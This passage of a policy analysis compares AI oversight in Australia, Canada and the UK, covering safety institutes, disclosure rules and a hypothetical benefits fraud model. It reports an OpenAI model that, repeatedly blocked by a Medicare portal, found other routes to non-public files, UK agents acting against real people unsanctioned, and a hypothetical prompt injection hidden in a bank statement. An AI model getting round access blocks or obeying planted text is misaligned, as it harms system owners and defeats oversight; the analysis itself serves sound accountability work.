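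Only one of the four teams tests models. The others mostly gather information and share it with whoever can use it. If the institute found that a popular chatbot readily helps users write scam messages impersonating a bank, it would pass the finding to the agencies responsible for scams, explain the technical side and record what they did. If they did nothing, it could press them or tell a minister, but it couldn't order the chatbot's developer to act.

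The institute doesn't advise the public. The National AI Centre, another part of the industry department, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses.

### What it has tested and published

Australia has taken part in the international network's joint tests of general-purpose models, AI agents and safeguards in different languages. At least some of this work predates the institute, because the department was already a member of the network.

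The institute is also working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit, to study what happens when AI agents interact. If two shops let agents set their prices, for example, each agent might behave well when tested alone, but together they might learn to keep prices high. The institute is also working with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, on alignment.

The institute has memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies and with the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Charlton, the UK agreement covers joint research and sharing information about AI's capabilities and how to test them. This could save the institute's small team a lot of work.

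By early December the institute did not appear to have published its own evaluation of any named frontier model. The ministers had promised that it would publish research for the public as well as for industry and academia. Six months is a short time, and some results are too sensitive to release, but people will need to see some of them if the institute is supposed to raise public trust.

### Why some reports called it a watchdog

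Ministers Ayres and Charlton promised in their press release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Information Age understandably but incorrectly reported from this that the institute would ensure companies complied.

A week later, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) described the institute's role more carefully. The institute would give existing regulators independent advice, and those regulators would remain responsible for harms in their own fields. The February briefing told Charlton more bluntly that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and "has no statutory powers". In March, the Australian Government (2026) publicly confirmed in its reply to a Senate inquiry that the institute "will not be a regulator".

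The enforcement powers belong to other bodies, including these.

| Problem | Who can act |
|---|---|
| Online abuse, including sexual deepfakes | eSafety Commissioner; police, if it is a crime |
| Unsafe AI in medical device software | Therapeutic Goods Administration |
| Misuse of personal information | Office of the Australian Information Commissioner |
| Misleading claims about an AI product | Australian Competition and Consumer Commission |
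| Poor control of AI in banks and insurers | Australian Prudential Regulation Authority and Australian Securities and Investments Commission |

These bodies know their own fields well, but none is responsible for frontier models in general. As in Canada, a dangerous general chatbot could fall outside every regulator's field, at least until it harmed someone. The Department of Home Affairs leads policy on AI and national security, but there is no sign that it could stop a model's release.

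### The decision to drop the mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 the industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Organisations that built or used such systems would have had to test them, manage their risks, keep records and make sure a human could intervene. They would also have had to tell people when a decision involved AI and give them a way to challenge the outcome.

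The government abandoned the proposal in 2025, according to Region (2026), a Canberra news site. It also scrapped a promised panel of AI experts after spending almost A$200,000 finding members.

The National AI Plan built on existing law instead, arguing mainly that most Australian law applies whatever technology someone uses. A Treasury review had found, for instance, that buyers of AI products have the same consumer protections as buyers of anything else. The department also argued that this approach was flexible and used regulators' existing expertise, while the government could pass narrow laws to fill any gaps it found. For example, the government had already clarified that the crime of sharing sexual images without consent covers deepfakes.

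Charlton defended the choice in a speech in early May 2026, which MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026) summarises. He said AI would be part of the whole economy, so "our approach is not to create an AI regulator". He wanted every regulator to treat AI as part of its job, and the institute to identify risks and assign them to the right agency.

This argument is strong where AI does something the law already regulates. The medicines regulator is better placed to judge diagnostic software than a new AI office would be. But the guardrails would have created duties that general law mostly lacks, such as testing a system before anyone gets hurt. Discrimination law, for example, protects a job applicant whom a biased program rejects, but she may never find out that a program was involved.

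### Kimberlee Weatherall's case for doing more

In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026), the University of Sydney law professor who led the February study of transparency statements, welcomed the institute but doubted that it was big enough. Weatherall was responding to a speech Charlton had given that week at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney, in which he warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way" and called the institute "a national testing capability".

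Weatherall put the institute's budget at A$29.4 million over four years and compared it with those of other countries' institutes. Australia's budget works out to about A$7.4 million a year, against A$11 million in Singapore and about A$10 million in Canada. Weatherall's figure for the UK, A$460 million, evidently covers several years, but the British institute's yearly budget is still many times Australia's. Singapore is the most awkward comparison for the government, because it has less than a quarter of Australia's population.

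AI companies spend far more than the institute does. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day just on searching its records for cases in which its models had misbehaved. At that rate, about six weeks of searching would cost as much as the institute's four-year budget.

Kate Chaney, a member of Parliament, had already called for A$100 million a year in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), more than 13 times the current average. She argued that this was a small part of the A$735 billion federal budget and could make Australia a leader in AI safety.

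Weatherall didn't think funding the institute would be enough. The article called for a digital duty of care, which would legally require online services to prevent foreseeable harm to their users, and for action to help people without good access to technology. It also pointed to a need for more computing power for public-interest research.

The government had answers to some of these concerns. It had already committed to a digital duty of care, and its model needs a smaller central body because regulators do the enforcing. Australia can also learn from British tests without repeating them all. But the institute needs staff who understand the results well enough to advise a dozen regulators, and A$7.5 million a year won't hire many such specialists when AI companies also want them. A larger budget would have helped with hiring. However, the institute also had no right to know what was happening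 inside a company, which more money wouldn't have changed and which turned out to matter more that year.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's researchers gave an internal model a question about public spending on medicines. The websites it visited included a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) gives the government's first account of what followed. The portal repeatedly blocked the model, which then looked for other ways to get the information. It reached files that were not public and wrote its own files to an internal server.

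The damage seems to have been small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, as saying the files held "aggregated medical statistics" and no individual's medical data.

The delay angered ministers more. OpenAI first told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It did so in an email to a public mailbox. Services Australia alerted the government's cyber security centre five days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after complaining to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

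Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to establish more of the facts before telling anyone, and now thought this was a mistake. He also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and explained that the incidents had happened during internal training and evaluation.

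The institute played a part in the response, apparently a modest one. Albanese put it on the taskforce that reviewed the incident, along with the new Office of AI, the national cyber security coordinator, Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. His department led the review, and the Signals Directorate helped with the forensic investigation. There is no public account of what the institute contributed, and nothing suggests that it knew about the breach before other agencies.

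The incident was a hard test for the policy of relying on existing law. The model was not on sale, so consumer law had no customer to protect. The files apparently contained no personal information, which left little for the privacy regulator to do. Computer crime laws were the most obvious fit, but those offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and here a model had chosen the method. In November it was still unclear whether anyone had broken Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

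### The plan for a separate regulator

The government had begun to change course before it knew about the breach. In July, Gupta (2026) reported in *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* that the government would create the Office of AI and legislate "Australian Standards for AI". As the title suggests, the early emphasis was on artists and data centres.

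On 10 November Albanese added frontier AI to the plan. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider making companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour. Another was to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six duties for AI companies:

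- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce serious risks from their models
- tell the government about cyber security incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain a safety and security framework
- adapt as the technology and the rules change.

The regulator that So describes as already established depends on legislation that was still pending in November. The government had not yet set the penalties.

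The reporting duty would have made the biggest difference in June if it had set a short deadline and covered models that a company uses only internally. The reference to controls during development suggests that the law might cover such models. But a company can report only the breaches it notices, and it may be tempted to conceal those that nobody else has detected. The penalty for concealment will therefore need to be much worse than the embarrassment of disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

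Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the standards but argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted companies to train models in Australia and saw the country's copyright licensing rules as the main barrier, but the government has ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining. Local data centres would be easier to inspect, but Australia can require companies that sell there to report incidents even if they train their models elsewhere.

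The new duties would apply to frontier AI companies operating in Australia, whereas the ten guardrails would also have bound organisations that used high-risk AI. A lender that uses a simple scoring program to reject applicants would still answer only to the existing regulators.

The government has not explained how the institute will work with the new regulator. Someone will have to judge the quality of companies' independent assessments, and the institute's technical team is an obvious choice. If the team took on that role, companies might become less open with its testers, which is also a worry in the UK.

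## Scope and enforceability compared

Canada requires the most disclosure about individual government tools, but only the government can enforce the requirement. A regulator can enforce Australia's new privacy duty, but an agency can meet that duty with a few lines in a privacy policy. The UK's disclosure rule is as hard to enforce as Canada's, though people there have stronger separate rights to challenge a public body. The following example traces one hypothetical tool through all three countries.

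### A fraud model in a national benefits department

Suppose a national benefits department launches a machine-learning model in January 2027 to look for fraud. The model scores each new claim from 0 to 100, using the claimant's payment history, changes of address and bank details. The department pauses payment on the 2% of claims with the highest scores and sends them to an official, who asks for documents and then pays or refuses each claim.

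If 1,000 of the 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the model flags 2,000 claims and is right about 400 of them, it does 20 times better than picking claims at random. But payments to 1,600 honest people still stop.

**Canada.** The department would have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) at the design stage. This would apply even though an official makes the final decision, because the Government of Canada lists estimating the probability of fraud in a transaction as a covered activity. If the model were rated Level II, the department would also need bias tests, a peer review and a senior official's approval. It would have to publish the AIA and at least a summary of the peer review before scoring any real claims, even in a pilot.

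Claimants would see a notice that an automated system plays a part in decisions. Anyone the official refused would also get individual reasons, which should explain the role of the score. An honest claimant who was paid six weeks late probably wouldn't get reasons, because they are required only when a decision denies a benefit or involves regulatory action.

If the department ignored these requirements, the Treasury Board could discipline it. A refused claimant could challenge the refusal, but would have no clear way to force the department to publish the algorithmic impact assessment.

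**The UK.** The department would need an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) record. *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* includes an example of a tool in scope, a machine-learning score that helps determine eligibility for benefits. The department could publish the record after launch, because *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, which explains the commitment in the spending controls, lets a team show how it plans to publish instead. The record could omit the signs of fraud that the model looks for. The department would also have to consider discrimination under the equality duty, and would almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, but it wouldn't have to publish either piece of work.

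If the official reviewed each case properly, data protection law wouldn't give the claimant the special safeguards for automated decisions. But the pause stops payment before any human looks at the claim. If several weeks without income counts as a significant effect, the pause itself could be an automated decision, and the claimant could demand information about it and human intervention. No court seems to have ruled on this point.

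A claimant could complain to the Information Commissioner's Office or seek judicial review if the department had never checked the model for bias. If the ATRS record were missing, the main pressure on the department would come from central officials when it next asked for money.

**Australia.** From 15 December 2026, the agency would have to assess the model's impact before launch, name an accountable owner and enter the model in its internal register. If the assessment rated the inherent risk as high, the agency would report the model to the Digital Transformation Agency. It wouldn't have to publish any of these documents.

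The agency's transparency statement would give the public a brief overview. The privacy policy would have to list the kinds of personal information the model uses and the kinds of decisions it helps officials make. It might also have to list the pause as a decision the program makes alone, since the Privacy Act counts failing to make a decision as making one. Neither rule would require the agency to tell a claimant that the model had flagged her claim.

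Agencies can word these statements so that they are accurate but not very informative. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which enforces the privacy duty, rewrote its own statement in October 2026 but left the date of the last update as "XXXXX". According to APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, the OAIC disclosed several uses of AI, including summarising material in regulatory work, and said it doesn't use AI to make statutory or administrative decisions. A benefits agency that uses AI to flag claims could truthfully say the same if officials make the final decisions.

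The OAIC could investigate and order changes if the privacy policy left the model out, but nobody has a comparable power over a misleading transparency statement.

None of the three countries clearly requires the department to publicly disclose that four out of five people it flagged were honest. Canada comes closest. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive required departments to publish information on how effective a system was, but a department could comply by reporting how much fraud it had found. The UK template has a performance field, where the vehicle standards agency entered "N/A" for its garage ratings.

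### The same model in a council, police force or intelligence agency

British councils administer some housing support, so a council could easily run a model like this. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages but does not require councils to publish a record. According to the Government Digital Service, Camden Council in London published one for RentSense, which identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent. A tenant in another borough might never learn that their council uses similar software. Data protection, freedom of information and equality law would still apply in both boroughs.

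In Canada, moving the model to a city would take it outside the federal directive. Quebec's law binds municipalities but covers only fully automated decisions, so it might apply to the pause but not to the official's refusal. Ontario still has no regulations to bring its AI duties into effect. Neither federal rule would cover an Australian council, and a claimant's rights would depend on state law. Under Western Australia's law, a covered council would have to tell people about significant automated decisions, which is more than the federal agency would have to do.

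Now suppose a police fraud squad uses the scores to choose whom to investigate. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) confirmed in its *Response* to a freedom of information request that British forces don't have to publish ATRS records "at present". DSIT held only two police records, one for DARAT, a tool used by Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, and one for West Midlands Police's analysis of sexual convictions. It pointed out that every chief constable had signed a covenant on the use of AI. Under the *Bridges* judgment, a force would still have to take reasonable steps to check the model for bias.

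Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024) lists the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force, among the bodies that have put systems through an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The federal directive covers decisions to investigate someone's conduct, but it doesn't bind city forces. The Australian Federal Police must publish a transparency statement about everything except its intelligence work, and is also subject to the Privacy Act duty.

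In all three countries, the public would probably learn nothing about an AI model run by an intelligence agency. The UK and Australia exempt their main intelligence agencies from the disclosure rules, and Canada exempts national security systems.

### A chatbot in place of the fraud model

If the department replaced the model with a chatbot that answered the public's questions about benefits, the UK would require the most disclosure. The chatbot would need an ATRS record simply because it interacts with the public. In Australia, the department would have to disclose in its transparency statement that people may interact with AI, but its privacy policy would have to cover the chatbot only if the chatbot's output substantially influenced a significant decision.

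The Canadian directive excludes a chatbot that directs clients to government websites but covers one that recommends a course of action to officers. A chatbot that tells a person whether she seems to qualify for a benefit falls between the two. If it wrongly tells her no and she never applies, she loses the money, but the department has made no administrative decision, so the directive's safeguards may never apply.

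### The transparency rules side by side

The table covers the main national disclosure rules but leaves out Canada's AI register, because no binding rule seems to require departments to supply entries.

| | Canada: directive and AIA | UK: ATRS | Australia: transparency statement | Australia: Privacy Act duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies covered | About 97 federal institutions | Central departments, and arm's-length bodies that deal with the public | 94 federal agencies | Most federal agencies; businesses with turnover above A$3 million |
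| Trigger | System makes or supports an administrative decision | Tool significantly influences a decision with public effect, or deals directly with the public | None; every covered agency must publish | Program uses personal information to make a significant decision or substantially help with one |
| Unit of disclosure | One system | One tool | The whole agency | Kinds of decisions and personal information |
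| Timing | Before launch | During pilot or full use, with no fixed deadline | Reviewed yearly, or after a significant change | From 10 December 2026 |
| Main exemptions | Unmodified systems from before April 2020; national security systems; the tax agency | Intelligence agencies; details that freedom of information law protects | Defence and intelligence; corporate entities | Main intelligence agencies; courts' judicial work; commercial secrets |
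| Legal force | Administrative rule | Administrative rule | Administrative rule | Statutory duty |
| Sanction | Treasury Board measures, from training to loss of authority | Central officials can withhold approval for spending | None | OAIC notices and orders; penalties, though it is unclear whether an agency could be fined |

Only one of the four duties is statutory, and it requires the least information about any particular tool. If the OAIC acted against an agency whose privacy policy omitted the fraud model, the agency might be able to comply by adding two accurate sentences to the policy.

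Britain's spending controls have one advantage over a penalty in that they apply before a department builds or buys a tool, when changing it is still cheap.

### The institutes side by side

| | UK AI Security Institute | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government body with no statutory powers | Office in the industry department, with research partners; no statutory powers | Branch of the industry department; no statutory powers |
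| Funding | £66 million a year | C$50 million over five years, plus C$50 million promised in 2026 | A$29.9 million over four years, as announced |
| Access to models | Voluntary access before release | Public models in joint tests; a memorandum with Cohere | Joint tests; memorandums with frontier companies |
| Can compel a developer to provide a model | No | No | No |
| Can stop a release | No | No | No |
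| Planned powers for government | Ministers' powers over AI used in essential services | None announced for frontier models | A separate regulator of frontier developers |

The UK institute's advantage comes from its money, staff and contacts, not its legal position. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI both described their work with it in October 2025 as voluntary. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The powers planned in Britain and Australia would go to ministers or a regulator, so the institutes still couldn't order a company to close such gaps.

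### Why the fraud model would not reach an institute

None of the institutes would normally examine the fraud model. It can't write malware or explain how to make a weapon, and its errors would affect only one department's claimants. A frontier model can end up in thousands of products, so an institute can help many more people by finding a flaw in such a model. The AI Security Institute's *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report* page lists work of this kind, including a test with its American counterpart of how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 can hack.

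Dividing the work this way makes sense while public bodies use simple models, but less so once they build services on frontier models. For example, the benefits department might give its officials an assistant built on a frontier model to read claimants' documents and summarise signs of fraud. A claimant could hide text in a bank statement instructing the model to describe the claim as low risk, and an official who read only the summary might never notice.

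The UK institute knows a lot about related weaknesses. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that safeguards are improving, but that testers still found a way around them on every system they examined. The department would need to know whether the trick works on its own assistant, with its own instructions and filters, and a test of the underlying model can't fully show that. An ATRS record might mention the risk, but the ATRS doesn't require the department to ask the institute for a test.

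When Canadian departments buy proprietary software for automated decisions, the directive already requires them to keep the right to test it and to authorise outsiders to do so. A department could therefore invite the Canadian institute to run the tests, if the institute had the staff.

The disclosure rules are also poorly suited to the institutes' own work. In 2026 the UK institute reported that, during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute was right to disclose this, but the ATRS probably did not require it to, because the standard covers tools that public bodies use for services and decisions. Canada's directive explicitly excludes systems used only for research.

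### The UK institute's work on GOV.UK Chat

The clearest case of an institute helping with a public service is GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that uses the government's online guidance to answer questions. When someone asks how to get a tax reference number, for example, the software searches about 100,000 pages for relevant passages and gives them to one of Anthropic's Claude models, which writes an answer with links to the sources. Separate guardrails block unsuitable questions and check the answer before the user sees it.

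The institute was involved well before the public launch. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that staff had made the chatbot misbehave in internal tests, and that the institute was advising them on common attacks before a pilot that November. According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the institute later took part in red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults, and was consulted on the guardrails. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) says it also helped carry out safety checks before the chatbot was released to all users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026.

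The chatbot's ATRS record, which DSIT published in October 2025, briefly summarises the results. The institute's jailbreak tests and a separate IT security check both found the chatbot resilient overall, with the caveat that nobody could guarantee every attack would fail. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd reported that the system had blocked every attempt to bypass its safeguards during the October pilot.

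She didn't say how many attempts there were. If there were 50, all unsuccessful, the true success rate for similar attacks could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The pilot had at most 2,000 users, and few of them can have been skilled attackers. The institute's own tests are therefore better evidence than the pilot, but the record has too little detail for an outsider to judge them.

For most users, a wrong answer is a bigger danger than a jailbreak. The Government Digital Service did its own accuracy testing, using automated grading and human experts. The record describes the method and includes a claim that the chatbot beats "industry standards", but it gives no scores. It still seems to describe the four-week pilot, although the chatbot has since opened to far more people.

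In 2024 the institute and the project team both belonged to DSIT, so the institute didn't need to negotiate for access as it does with frontier developers. That made cooperation easy, but it also meant that one part of the department was checking another's flagship project, with no power to delay the launch.

There appears to be no public record of the Canadian or Australian institute testing a government service in this way. The Australian institute's job includes advising other agencies, so it may have done similar work privately. Its known role in the Medicare portal incident was to help review a breach by a company's model, not to check a system the government had chosen to deploy.

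### Research on whether disclosure changes what officials do

No published study appears to have compared how officials in these countries behave with and without a public register or impact assessment. The available research mostly examines the disclosures themselves. The Toronto study of Canada's register, the two Australian studies of transparency statements and the OAIC's check of agencies' websites help to show what the public can learn, but none measures whether officials treat claimants more carefully.

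Kaye studied the Canadian AIA over time and found that its designers had repeatedly evaluated the process and updated its criteria. This is evidence that the officials who run the AIA learn from experience, but not that the departments that fill in the questionnaire build better systems as a result.

Canada already has some of the material for a better study. A researcher who obtained a department's unpublished design-stage AIA could compare it with the published one to see which safeguards the department had added. Interviews with staff could then explore whether the questionnaire prompted those additions or the department had already planned them. Few AIAs exist, so the results would be more useful as case studies than as statistics.

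In Australia, the OAIC could repeat its check of the same 23 agencies a year after the privacy duty starts. If the number disclosing their use of automation rose from four to 15, the law would be a likely cause, though the OAIC's planned changes to its freedom of information guidelines could also have contributed.

Neither study would show what happened to claimants. For the hypothetical fraud model, a researcher would want to compare how long officials delayed honest claimants' payments, and how often a tribunal overturned a refusal, before and after the department published its record. Comparing these results with those of a similar model that has no public record would help, since delays might fall simply because the department hired more staff. Departments already hold most of this information in their case files, but none of the disclosure rules requires them to release it.
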